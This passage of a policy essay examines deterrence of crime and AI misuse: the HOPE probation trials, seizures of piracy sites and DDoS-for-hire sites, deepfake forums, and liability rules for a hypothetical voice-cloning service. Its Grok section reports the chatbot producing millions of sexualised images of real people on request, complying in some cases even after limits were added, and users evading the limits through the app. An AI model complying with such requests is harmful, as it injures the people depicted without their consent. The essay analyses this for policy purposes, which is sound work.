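Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) tried to deter probation violations by making punishment certain. On ordinary probation, officers tended to let many violations pass and then ask a judge to send the person to prison for years. In 2004, Judge Steven Alm of Honolulu instead began warning probationers in open court that every failed drug test or missed appointment would mean jail. He had them tested at random and jailed violators almost at once, typically for a few days.

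*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports a trial that randomly assigned 330 probationers to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. After a year, the HOPE group had failed 13% of drug tests, compared with 46% in the ordinary probation group, and judges had sentenced them to about half as many days behind bars. The number of days judges gave for a violation varied, but it was unrelated to later violations. This last comparison was not randomised, but the result fits Nagin's curve.

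The US government then paid for a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues randomly assigned 1,504 people to HOPE or ordinary probation (*Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, 2018). They also summarised a later follow-up of the Hawaiian participants, in which HOPE's original advantage had shrunk.

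| Outcome, HOPE against ordinary probation | Hawaii, one year | Hawaii, long-term follow-up | Four mainland sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest (new charge in the follow-up) | 21% against 47% | 42% against 47% | 40% against 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% against 15% | 13% against 27% | 25% against 22% |

On the mainland, HOPE did not reduce arrests, revocations or convictions, and it cost more, mainly because of extra jail and drug treatment. HOPE probationers averaged 0.5 new convictions each, against 0.3 for the others, according to CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's site for rating programmes. A smaller trial of a similar programme in Delaware also found no reduction in drug use or crime.

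Civil Beat's *Hawaii Probation Program Is Often Copied But Does It Work* (2016) reported Alm's answer that HOPE works when courts run it properly. He later told Lattimore's team that the sanctions were meant to support a strong rehabilitation programme. But the team rated the four sites' adherence to the model as good to excellent, and all four already assessed probationers' needs and referred them to treatment. The sites struggled most to hold hearings within three days of a violation, though three-quarters of violators had one within a week. The Marron Institute, speaking for the New York University group that Hawken had joined, conceded in *Experimental Findings on HOPE Probation* that the results were "not especially favorable".

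A better explanation may be that ordinary probation at these sites differed from ordinary probation in Honolulu. In two of the sites, courts revoked the probation of only 9% and 13% of the comparison group, which left HOPE little room for improvement. In at least two, revocation could mean as little as 90 days in prison, so the programme's threat was weaker than in Honolulu, where Alm talked of 5, 10 or 20 years. If so, HOPE succeeded in Hawaii partly because of the severity of the threatened punishment.

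The replication did find effects on the conduct that HOPE monitored. *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (National Institute of Justice, 2018) reports that 30% of HOPE probationers missed a visit to their officer, compared with 44% of the comparison group, and 11% failed to pay fines and fees, compared with 18%. Fewer HOPE probationers also tested positive for drugs at interviews some months later. HOPE made punishment nearly certain for missing an appointment but did not make the police more likely to solve a burglary, which may be why it reduced probation violations more than crimes such as burglary.

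### Why offenders might respond less to severity

The simplest explanation is that people care less about punishment that is far away. Suppose a year in prison that starts today is as bad as losing 100, and an impatient person gives each later year 70% of the weight of the one before. A sentence of *T* years then costs him

100 × (1 − 0.7^*T*) / (1 − 0.7)

which is 277 for five years, 324 for ten and never more than 333 for any number. Doubling a five-year sentence adds only 17% to the threat, while doubling the chance of serving it adds 100%.

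This undermines the estimate that five years in prison, each equivalent to a $39,000 loss, would deter a voice-cloning fraudster with a 2% chance of being sanctioned. If he discounts later years at this rate, even a life sentence is equivalent to losing only $130,000, less than the $195,000 needed, so no prison term will deter him. At a 10% chance of being sanctioned, a penalty equivalent to losing $35,000 is enough, which is less than a year in prison.

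Discounting is compatible with Becker's theory. If offenders discount the future, years are a bad measure of severity, and judges can be right about certainty even if offenders do not enjoy risk. Delay would also weaken deterrence, since a sentence that starts two years after the crime would matter about half as much to the offender. The evidence for discounting is mixed. Lee and McCrary explain the missing drop in crime at 18 mainly by poor self-control, and Hawken and Kleiman based their case for HOPE on impulsive offenders. But young Italians responded to extra months as much as older ones did, and Nagin notes that a person facing prison might rationally want to get it over with.

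Another explanation is that people act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. If *p̂* is the probability a person has in mind, he offends when *g* > *p̂* × *f*, and a change in police numbers or sentencing law matters only if he notices it. In surveys, people who think punishment is more certain report less offending, or less intention to offend, though what they say may differ from what they do. In Hjalmarsson's survey, young men who reached adulthood thought their chance of jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but reported no clear change in behaviour. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of Chalfin and McCrary's review, adds that people tend to overestimate rare events. Where they think the chance of detection is very low, a small change in it could therefore have a large effect, which might explain why advertising a crackdown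 sometimes works.

Part of the apparent deterrent effect of severity may also be *incapacitation*, the fall in crime that comes from keeping offenders locked up. Drago and colleagues cite Steven Levitt's 1996 estimate that each prisoner released is associated with 15 more crimes a year, but that figure combines deterrence and incapacitation. Kessler and Levitt tried to isolate deterrence by looking at crime just after California lengthened sentences for people who would have gone to prison anyway. Those people would at first have been locked up under either law, so an early fall in crime had to come from the threat of a longer sentence. Some crime rates fell by 4%. Police studies can also mix the two effects, because more officers make more arrests. This is less of a problem for studies of hot-spot patrols if, as Nagin thinks, the patrols work mainly by stopping crimes before there is anyone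 to arrest.

### What carries over to people who misuse AI

The researchers measured the behaviour of Italian ex-prisoners with an average age of 39, Hawaiian probationers with an average of 17 previous arrests, teenagers in Florida, and people who commit street crime in Minneapolis. None of the researchers studied people who misuse AI, so extending their findings to AI misuse is inference, and some of the findings apply better than others.

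The weak effect of very long sentences probably carries over to AI misuse, because it doesn't depend on the type of crime and the likely reasons for it are at least as strong here. A teenager who fakes a nude picture of a classmate on impulse is not comparing three years in prison with six. A fraud gang abroad may plan more carefully, but if its members think they will never be arrested, a longer sentence will hardly deter them. Three-strikes laws may have led some criminals to kill witnesses, and harsher penalties for AI misuse could similarly push careful offenders to hide better, for example by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

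The finding that certainty deters is harder to apply to AI misuse because it rests on the visible presence of police in the street. Denmark's experience in 1944 suggests that such presence matters less for fraud. An anonymous user sees no officer, so the police can deter him only as apprehension agents, the role for which Nagin found the least evidence of deterrence. If he lives abroad, they may identify him but be unable to arrest him, in which case the probability of arrest stays near zero however good the detectives are. Studies of police action against illegal online services and their customers are closer to this case than studies of patrols.

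An identity check at sign-up or a block on a suspicious voice sample might act as a sentinel, since the user encounters it before committing the fraud. But it would have to work without much fear of arrest, and its effect may come simply from making the fraud harder.

HOPE transfers badly to AI misuse because it needed a judge who knew each probationer's name, could test him at random and could jail him within days. A firm can impose an equally quick and mild penalty by closing an account soon after a suspicious request, but the user, unlike a probationer, can come back under another name. The mainland results also suggest that even when monitoring works, users might behave better on the monitored service but commit as much fraud as before by other means.

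Perceived risk is a more promising deterrent for first-time and impulsive users, because they know little about their real chance of arrest and an arrest would harm their reputations more than a professional criminal's. A warning that the service can trace a cloned voice to an account, or a well-publicised arrest, might therefore deter them more than the actual risk would if they knew it. The effect could fade as users learn from one another how rarely anyone is caught.

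The Italian pardon is a guide to a smaller group, the fraudsters whom a court has already convicted. They have been identified and know exactly how many extra months they would serve if they offended again, and a suspended sentence costs the state nothing unless they do. On the Italian figures, such a threat might noticeably reduce repeat offending, including by young people. In the voice-cloning example, the threat would reach about 20 of the 1,000 fraudsters each year.

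## Is it better to pursue the users of a harmful service or the service itself?

Studies of online enforcement are a better guide to what deters anonymous internet users than evidence from police patrols. Since the early 2010s, economists and computer scientists have measured what happened online after governments or firms acted against the users of a harmful service, the service itself, or both. Most of this research concerns pirated music, paid cyberattacks and sexual images, and studies of AI services have only begun to appear.

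The main objection to closing a service is *displacement*, the movement of wrongdoers to another service or method after enforcement. Suppose a service carries a share *s* of all the misuse, and a fraction *d* of that misuse moves elsewhere when the service closes. Total misuse then falls by

*s* × (1 − *d*)

Closing a service that accounts for 40% of misuse cuts the total by 40% if none of it moves to other services, but by 10% if three-quarters of it moves. Researchers who count misuse only at the closed service will therefore overstate the benefit, and those who count it only at rival services will miss the benefit.

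### Pirated music and films

France went after users. Under a 2009 law known as Hadopi, the authorities warned people suspected of downloading music illegally and threatened penalties if they carried on. Danaher, Smith and colleagues, in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared the four major record labels' iTunes sales in France with their sales in a control group of European countries. The effect of the law is then

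(French sales after − French sales before) − (control sales after − control sales before)

so anything that moved sales everywhere, such as a popular new phone, drops out. French sales rose by 22–25% as people became aware of the law. They rose more in the genres with the most piracy, which is what one would expect if the law turned some pirates into customers.

Danaher and colleagues (2012) disclosed in an earlier version of the paper that the music industry's trade body paid Danaher to present these results to it, though they carried out the research independently. In a blog post responding to how people were using the study, Danaher, Smith and Telang stressed that they had asked only whether the law raised iTunes sales, which did not settle the wider policy questions.

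Sweden's IPRED law took effect in April 2009. It lets copyright holders request the personal details of suspected pirates (Digital Trends). Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, used Norway and Finland as controls and found that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. After that, the effects almost disappeared. People may have taken the threat seriously until they noticed that little came of it, although traffic and sales figures can't confirm this.

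The best-known action against a piracy service was the American government's closure of Megaupload, a file-storage site that many people used to share films. Economists who also studied Hadopi estimated that the closure raised digital film revenue by 6–10%. This figure already accounts for pirates who switched to another illegal site, since they bought nothing. It is smaller than the French figure, but the two are hard to compare because the French one concerns music and a threat to every pirate in the country rather than films and a single site.

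### Attacks for hire

A *booter* is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Customers have included teenagers disrupting online school exams and gamers knocking their opponents offline. Like a misused AI system, a booter lets people do harm that would otherwise take technical skill, but it has almost no lawful customers, unlike most AI services.

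This market has the best evidence because researchers can estimate the total number of attacks, wherever the attackers buy them. They run *honeypots*, machines that pose as the badly configured servers that booters exploit, and they also record the running totals that most booters publish to impress customers. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, analysed five years of honeypot data. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a later and larger police campaign. Both teams fitted a model of roughly this form:

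log(expected weekly attacks) = trend + season + *β* × (1 during an intervention, 0 otherwise)

Using data from one network of honeypots, Vu and colleagues estimated that attacks after the first round of seizures in 2022 were about 39% below the level expected without the seizures (*β* ≈ −0.5), with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 62%. Three other sources also showed a significant fall, and the team estimated the overall reduction at 20–40%.

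| Intervention | Aimed at | Change in attacks | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-publicised court cases, 2015–2018 | Mainly operators | No consistent effect | None |
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | Advertising | Significant fall | 13 weeks |
| British police adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Would-be users | Flat in the UK, rising elsewhere | Until the adverts stopped |
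| 15 web addresses seized, December 2018 | Services | Down by a third | At least 10 weeks |
| 49 web addresses seized, December 2022 | Services | Down 20–40% | Six weeks at most |
| 13 web addresses seized, May 2023 | Services | No significant effect | None |

Collier and colleagues reported that the effect of the 2018 operation lasted at least ten weeks, while Vu and colleagues later described the recovery as taking about six. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019) independently measured the operation's effect using traffic data from internet providers and exchange points, and also found only a temporary fall.

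The December 2022 seizures show that a crackdown can hurt the services without doing much to reduce the harm. The FBI and its partners took down 48 booters, about half of those active at the time. Twenty-three never came back. The other 25 returned in a median of 19 hours, mostly under nearly identical names, but most of their customers did not follow, and traffic to the new addresses was 80–90% lower than to the old ones. Yet within about six weeks there were as many attacks as before. Small new booters made up much of the difference, and the two largest existing booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived the whole campaign.

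Even the six-week fall may be partly seasonal, because attacks often drop around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. After a second police operation in May, all 11 booters returned within days and the number of attacks barely changed. Some members of the research team had helped the police monitor and rank the booters before the seizures, so any bias was probably towards finding that the seizures worked.

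Police also tried to deter customers. For six months, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that warned people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries kept rising, and the difference vanished soon after the adverts ended. Richard Clayton, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Krebs on Security (2020) that the campaign cost less than £10,000. Police in other European countries later tried similar adverts, with mixed short-term results.

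In 2022 the agency went further and set up fake booters, which let people register and then showed them a warning. These sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded within a week or so of its peak. Vu and colleagues also read posts on HackForums, a large hacking forum where users had mocked the British police as incapable five years earlier. Now more of them feared arrest, and few still claimed that booters were legal. This suggests that the campaign raised perceived risk, but attacks still recovered. Either perceived risk alone was not enough, or the people still buying attacks did not post on HackForums.

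The effect of arresting customers is harder to assess. In one week of December 2016, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and questioned and cautioned 101. This happened in the 13 weeks after HackForums closed its booter market, so any effect of the arrests would be difficult to separate from that of the closure.

### Drug markets and sex advertising

Displacement can work in the police's favour. When police seized AlphaBay, a drug market on the dark web (websites that people reach through anonymising software), many of its customers moved to a rival, Hansa, without knowing that the Dutch police were monitoring its server. Vu and colleagues cite this as a precedent for the fake booters. They also cite interviews and forum research which found that dark-web crackdowns had minor deterrent effects. Some users gave up, some moved to another site and some changed their methods.

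A larger displacement followed the passage of two American laws against sex trafficking in 2018. Two big sites for sex advertisements closed within two weeks. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) summarizes what other researchers found. Within months there were more advertisements and visitors on offshore sites that American courts could not reach, and there was no apparent change in violence against women or arrests for prostitution. The paper also cites studies of dark-web markets and extremist sites with similar results.

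### Deepfake forums after MrDeepfakes

Their own subject is AI-generated sexual images of real people. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill making it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down after a service provider cut it off. Users therefore faced a new threat of prosecution just as a major service disappeared.

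Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for the effect on three other sites: 4chan, an anonymous forum, and two that they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. For each site they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of the site's ordinary pornography sections that had tracked its deepfake section before the House vote. The estimated effect in week *t* is

*Y*(*t*) − [*w*₁*X*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*X*₂(*t*) + …]

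where *Y* is the number of posts in the deepfake section, each *X* is the number in an ordinary section, and the weights *w* add up to one. If the deepfake section had gone on behaving like its weighted average, the difference would have stayed near zero.

Activity rose on all three sites. Over the next 23 weeks, Website A's deepfake section averaged 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control, and 111 more people a week who were new or had been inactive for two months. Website B's "AI-generated" section averaged 103 more posts a week, and a 4chan board for sexual requests averaged about 3,300 more. In a sample of 1,000 threads from that board, 86% began with a request for a fake sexual image. Most of these requests seemed to be for images of private individuals, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

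To test whether the increases were due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if it had been the one affected. Website A's deepfake section diverged from its control more than any of the 26 others did. The result for 4chan is weaker, because only nine comparison boards were usable, so the smallest possible *p*-value was 0.1. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days just before the vote.

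The researchers conclude that the two events mainly moved activity between sites. Their evidence that the events did not suppress activity is stronger than their evidence that users moved. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that number. Even if MrDeepfakes was much busier towards the end, its displaced users probably cannot account for the increase. Better and cheaper AI tools are a more likely explanation, since they would increase the number of deepfakes without affecting ordinary pornography. The synthetic control cannot remove a trend that ordinary sections do not share. Website A's increase also began in mid-March, before the vote and around the time that British online safety rules took effect.

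The study cannot separate the effect of the threat to users from the effect of the site's closure, and neither measure was very strong. The law was new, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that any of the three sites was taking images down. They also mention CivitAI, a site for sharing AI image models, which revised its policies in anticipation of the law and accepted cryptocurrency after mainstream payment firms withdrew. They did not measure how either change affected the number of images.

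### The limits on Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok has its own account there, and in December 2025 users began asking it to undress people in photographs that others had posted. It published the results in the same thread, so users no longer had to find a tool, upload a picture and then find somewhere to post it.

On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's X account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. Around 8 January, X limited image generation through the account to paying subscribers. The following week, it said that the account would no longer edit pictures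 of real people into revealing clothing. According to the German broadcaster DW, this second limit also applied to subscribers.

The number of images fell significantly after the first step, but Conger and colleagues do not say by how much. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing also fell, from 53% of a sample of 20,000 in late December to fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January.

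This before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the limits, because the craze that Musk's post helped to set off may have been fading anyway. The second measurement also came at about the time X announced its rule on revealing clothing, so either the first step and the public outcry caused much of the decline or X applied the rule before announcing it. The change in who made the images is easier to attribute to the first step. Subscribers made only 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards, so X had shut out the accounts responsible for the other 78%, though some of those people may have subscribed.

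Abuse continued under the limits. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled Grok's public conversations between 19 February and 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which it had made an image. An open-source AI model flagged suspicious conversations, and a person checked each one. In about 3%, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. This 3% is not comparable to the earlier 53%, which included anyone in minimal clothing, whether or not the person was real or had agreed to it. The study has no equivalent sample from before January, so it cannot show whether the rate had fallen.

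Users could also get around X's limits by switching to Grok's own app and website, which the limits did not cover. AI Forensics found far more explicit material there in January, including nudity and sexual acts. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI's site was still hosting such images of celebrities months later, and that they disappeared after reporters asked about them. Nobody has published a count of how many people switched from the X account to the app. An order covering all of the firm's products would have closed this route.

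### Users and services compared

Pursuing a service gives enforcers one target instead of many. After the 2022 seizure of 49 booter web addresses, visitors from 653,107 internet addresses tried to reach the seized sites or fake ones run by police. In a 2024 operation, police picked out 300 booter users for follow-up, equal to about one for every 2,200 of those internet addresses, though an address is not the same as a person.

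Misuse can be concentrated in a few users, though. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases on Grok to 839 users, of whom 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases and nine people for 20%. Banning those 170 accounts would have prevented more than half of the sampled abuse, provided that their owners did not return. X was in a good position to keep them out, since by then image requests came from paying subscribers. Restricting a service in this way can make its worst users easier to pursue, because paid accounts are harder to replace than free ones and leave billing records.

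The cheapest interventions did not involve arrests or seizures. The British adverts cost under £10,000 for six months, and the police did not need to know who read them. A phone call between HackForums' owner and an FBI agent directly prompted the site to close its booter market, although this followed a series of damaging attacks and arrests. Seizures require much more work. For the 2022 operation, researchers tested the booters every week, investigators bought attacks as evidence, and police in several countries had to coordinate with American hosting firms and domain registrars. X changed Grok at its own expense after several governments had opened investigations.

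Neither approach clearly works for longer. Threats to users worked for about six months in Sweden and for as long as the adverts ran in Britain, while booter seizures worked for between six and about ten weeks. In both countries, the benefit seems to have depended on users still believing the threat. A seizure works only until someone opens a replacement, which can take less than a day for a booter.

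X is a different kind of target because it was not trying to hide and had a large lawful business to protect. A booter operator who loses his web address buys another one. A firm such as X can be fined or sued again if it drops its safeguards, and a change to its software reaches every user at once. Sanctions should therefore have a more lasting effect on firms like X than on outlaw sites, but the Grok figures run only to March 2026, so they cannot confirm this. Pressure on such firms would also do little about the volunteers on 4chan who make images for others.

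The harm to lawful users also depends on the kind of service. They lose almost nothing when a booter closes, but closing Megaupload cut people off from files they had every right to store. About 97% of Grok's image conversations in the spring sample did not contain confirmed abuse, so shutting down the feature would have blocked far more honest requests than abusive ones. The paywall had some of the same effect because it excluded everyone who would not pay, whatever they wanted to draw. X's rule on revealing clothing was narrower, inconveniencing, say, a swimwear shop editing photographs of its own models but leaving other lawful requests alone.

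## Who should pay when the user cannot?

Suppose a salesman at an insurance brokerage clones his customers' voices and uses the copies to approve policies that nobody asked for. A court could fine him, his employer or both, but its choice may not affect how much of the fine each finally bears. Polinsky and Shavell explain this by treating the employer as a *principal* and the salesman as its *agent*, someone who acts on the principal's behalf. The two have a contract, which can set each one's share of the fine regardless of how the court divides it. If the court fines the salesman and he is more averse to the risk than the firm is, the firm can promise to cover his fine in return for lower pay. If the court fines the firm, the firm can take the money out of his commission.

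AI firms can shift costs in much the same way. A developer that has to pay for misuse may charge deployers higher access fees, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) points out, and deployers can raise their own prices in turn.

This only works if both parties can pay. Suppose the fine is $10,000 and the salesman owns $5,000. If the court fines only him, he and his employer together pay only $5,000. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the court should fine the principal, or at least make it pay the part the agent cannot. If the principal is risk neutral and some offences go undetected, the right fine is still the harm divided by the probability of detection. A firm that expects to pay that much has good reason to supervise its staff.

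Polinsky and Shavell also think it can be worth threatening the salesman with prison, even when his employer can pay the whole fine. The employer can only punish him financially, by withholding his pay or dismissing him. If that costs him less than he makes from the fake approvals, he will carry on at the employer's expense. The argument is stronger for a voice-cloning service and a fraudulent customer, because the service has no wages to withhold and may not know the customer's real name. So even if the service pays, there is still reason to prosecute the fraudsters whom police catch.

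### People with too little to lose

A person or firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes is *judgment-proof*. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this changes behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because he cannot lose more than that. He may therefore take up activities that do more harm than good. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

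He may also take too little care. Suppose a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It would save the victims $5,000 on average, so it is worth taking. But it would save a person with $30,000 only $1,500, so he skips it. (Negligence weakens this effect. If the law excuses anyone who takes the precaution, he avoids a 10% chance of losing $30,000, which is worth $3,000 to him, and he takes it.)

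Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates the judgment-proof wrongdoer, who cannot pay, from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches. Earlier writers had used the two terms interchangeably. The hypothetical voice-cloning fraudster is both, since he has $5,000 and a 2% chance of being caught. Courts would collect an average of $100 for each $10,000 loss. If police caught every fraudster, courts would collect $5,000. If every fraudster could pay in full but police still caught only 2%, courts would collect an average of $200, so the main obstacle is catching them.

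Most of the remedies Shavell considered do little about fraudsters. The state can make people buy liability insurance before they do something risky, as most American states do with drivers, so that they pay for the expected harm in advance. Few would buy enough cover voluntarily, because a person with $30,000 who bought a $100,000 policy would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have to pay. But a fraudster is unlikely to find an insurer for his own fraud, and Shavell notes that courts may void a policy that covers conduct against public policy. The state can also require a minimum level of assets. For voice cloning, the minimum would have to be $200,000 to deter a fraudster with a 2% chance of being caught, and hardly any honest customer has that much.

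Prison is another option, but it is expensive. The remaining option is *extended liability*, which makes someone connected with the wrongdoer pay as well. Shavell expected it to reduce harm to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the wrongdoer does.

### Hay and Spier's model

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) applied this idea to products such as guns and lawnmowers. They asked whether the manufacturer should pay when a customer injures someone else, by accident or on purpose.

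In their model, many identical manufacturers compete, so each sells at cost. A manufacturer spends *x* on the safety of each unit, for example by adding a gun lock. The buyer can see how safe the product is, and then takes precautions that cost him *y*. Hay and Spier suggest that for a criminal, *y* could include the effort of finding a legal job instead. Each unit has a probability *r* of causing harm *h* to someone else, and *r* falls as *x* or *y* rises. The buyer can pay at most *w*. The manufacturer can pay any amount but cannot control the buyer after the sale.

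Hay and Spier compare two strict liability rules:

- Under *consumer-only liability*, the buyer pays for the harm until his money runs out, and the victim bears the rest.
- Under *residual liability*, the buyer pays first and the manufacturer pays whatever he cannot.

If buyers can pay in full for any harm, consumer-only liability gives the best possible result. Buyers are careful because they are liable. They will also pay extra for a safety feature that lowers their expected liability by more than it costs, so manufacturers compete to provide it. And they buy the product only if it is worth more to them than its full cost, including the harm.

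Now suppose that all buyers are equally poor, so *w* is less than *h*. Under consumer-only liability, the product sells for *x* and each unit costs the buyer

*x* + *y* + *r* × *w*

in total, which leaves out part of the harm. Buyers take too little care, see little point in paying for safety features, and buy too much. Under residual liability, a manufacturer has to add its expected payments to the price, which becomes *x* + *r* × (*h* − *w*). The buyer's total cost is then

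*x* + *r* × (*h* − *w*) + *y* + *r* × *w* = *x* + *y* + *r* × *h*

The buyer's wealth cancels out of the total, which equals the full cost to society. Buyers therefore buy the right amount, and manufacturers that make their products safer can undercut those that do not. Buyers are still too careless, since they risk only *w*, but no strict liability rule can fix that. Making the manufacturer pay for all the harm would remove even that incentive to be careful. Hay and Spier show that residual liability is the best strict liability rule in this case.

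Taxes or compulsory insurance could raise the product's price enough to bring sales down to the right level, but neither would by itself get manufacturers to design safer products.

### When buyers are not alike

Residual liability can work poorly when some buyers are more dangerous than others and manufacturers cannot tell them apart. Everyone then pays the same price, which includes the *average* harm per buyer. The best single price would instead include the *marginal* harm, which is the harm done by buyers who would leave if the price rose slightly.

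Hay and Spier give an example of a product that costs $10 to make. Of every 100 potential buyers, 99 do no harm and value the product at $12.99, while one does $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. None of them can pay for any harm. If only consumers are liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. Each harmless buyer gains $2.99, the dangerous buyer values the product at one cent more than the combined cost of making it and the harm, and society is $296.02 better off.

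Under residual liability, the manufacturers have to collect $300 from 100 buyers, so the price rises by $3 to $13. That is one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay, so they all leave. The manufacturers then have to collect the full $300 from the one remaining buyer, who still buys at $310. Society's gain falls from $296.02 to one cent, and the $300 of harm still happens.

The example is extreme, but the result has the same direction in less extreme cases. If dangerous buyers are less sensitive to price than safe ones, residual liability shrinks the market too much and may be worse than consumer-only liability. If dangerous buyers are more sensitive to price, residual liability doesn't shrink the market enough, but it is still better than consumer-only liability. A court could correct the price by making manufacturers pay less than the shortfall in the first case and more in the second,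 but it would need to know a lot about the market, and changing the payment would also change how much manufacturers spend on safety.

Differences in wealth cause another problem. Suppose a properly designed product costs $20 to make and does an average of $5 of harm when the buyer has no money. Under residual liability, manufacturers have to charge such buyers $25. Buyers with money pay for the harm they cause, so manufacturers could sell to them for $20, but then poor buyers would claim to be rich. Manufacturers can separate the two groups by offering the rich a product with $5 of extra safety features, also for $25. Rich buyers choose it because it lowers their liability, and poor buyers gain nothing from switching. However, the extra features cost more than the harm they prevent. Hay and Spier conclude that residual liability is still better if enough buyers are poor, and consumer-only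 liability is better if few are.

### The bill for the voice-cloning service

Under residual liability, the invented voice-cloning service would pay $9.9 million a year, assuming that every fraud can be traced to it. Courts would collect $5,000 from each of the 20 fraudsters whom police catch, and the service would pay the other $5,000. It would also pay the full $10,000 in each of the remaining 980 cases. The total comes to $9,900 per fraud, or $9.90 per account.

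If the service passes this on equally, its honest customers pay 99.9% of it. A fraudster also pays $9.90 more, which will not deter him from a $4,000 gain. This is the bad case Hay and Spier describe, in which the dangerous buyers barely respond to price. If a tenth of the honest customers left because of the increase, the charge would rise to $11, because almost the same bill would be spread over about 900,000 accounts.

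So in this example the price increase prevents no fraud. But residual liability does get victims their money back, in effect through insurance that the service's customers buy for the public. It also means the service saves $9,900 for each fraud it prevents, so it has a reason to look for cheaper ways to prevent fraud.

Now suppose that only half the frauds can be traced to the service, and that police are equally likely to catch a fraudster whether or not the fraud can be traced to it.

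| Per year | Only fraudsters liable | Residual liability, all frauds traced | Residual liability, half traced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudsters pay | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Service pays | $0 | $9.9 million | $4.95 million |
| Victims lose | $9.9 million | $0 | $4.95 million |
| Service's cost per account | $0 | $9.90 | $4.95 |
| Service's saving per fraud prevented | $0 | $9,900 | $4,950 |

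Honest customers pay half as much, but the service will no longer adopt a safeguard that costs, say, $7,000 per fraud prevented, even though each fraud costs the victim $10,000. The service has become a partly disappearing defendant. Hay and Spier note that a low chance of being held responsible has much the same effect as having too little money to pay damages.

One remedy, based on the *h*/*p* rule from the theory of fines, is to double what the service pays for each fraud traced to it, to an average of $19,800. An established firm, unlike a fraudster, may be able to pay that. The extra money could go to the state, so that victims do not receive more than they lost. But doubling the payment also doubles what the firm saves by keeping a fraud untraceable, for example by deleting logs early or leaving out the marks that identify its audio. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by Arlen on a similar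 problem, in which companies avoid monitoring their employees because they would be liable for what they found. The higher payment would therefore have to come with a rule requiring services to keep records.

### How well the assumptions fit AI services

The assumption that users cannot pay for the harm fits deliberate misuse well. Hay and Spier warn that suing manufacturers makes practical sense only if the amount users cannot pay is large enough to justify the legal costs, and here it is 99% of the harm. But they also assume that victims get compensation automatically. A person who has lost $10,000 and has no recording of the call may find it hard to show which service made the voice, and a lawyer could cost more than she would recover.

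Fraudsters are probably insensitive to price, but other misusers may not be. When X restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, it shut out accounts that had made 78% of the images. Some belonged to people making sexualised pictures for amusement, many of whom might not pay even a few dollars, so a higher price could reduce their misuse. But the 78% includes harmless requests, so it does not show whether abusive users were quicker to leave than honest ones.

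Hay and Spier assume a competitive market in which price equals cost. A service with market power might absorb some of the liability cost instead of passing it all on. Hay and Spier expect residual liability to change prices in that case too, though not necessarily for the better. Many AI services also have a free tier, which has no price to raise. The firm might recover the cost from paying customers, limit free use or close the free tier. Hua and Spier's *Platform Liability Rules* (2023) studies a related problem, in which a platform earns money from advertising or data, so each additional consumer brings in revenue but also increases the harm.

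The firm may also be judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for firms with considerable assets this matters only in large catastrophes. But *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that AI legal services often come from young companies with little money, and the same could be true of voice cloning. Like the fraudster, a start-up with $3 million would ignore most of a $9.9 million bill, because it cannot pay more than it has.

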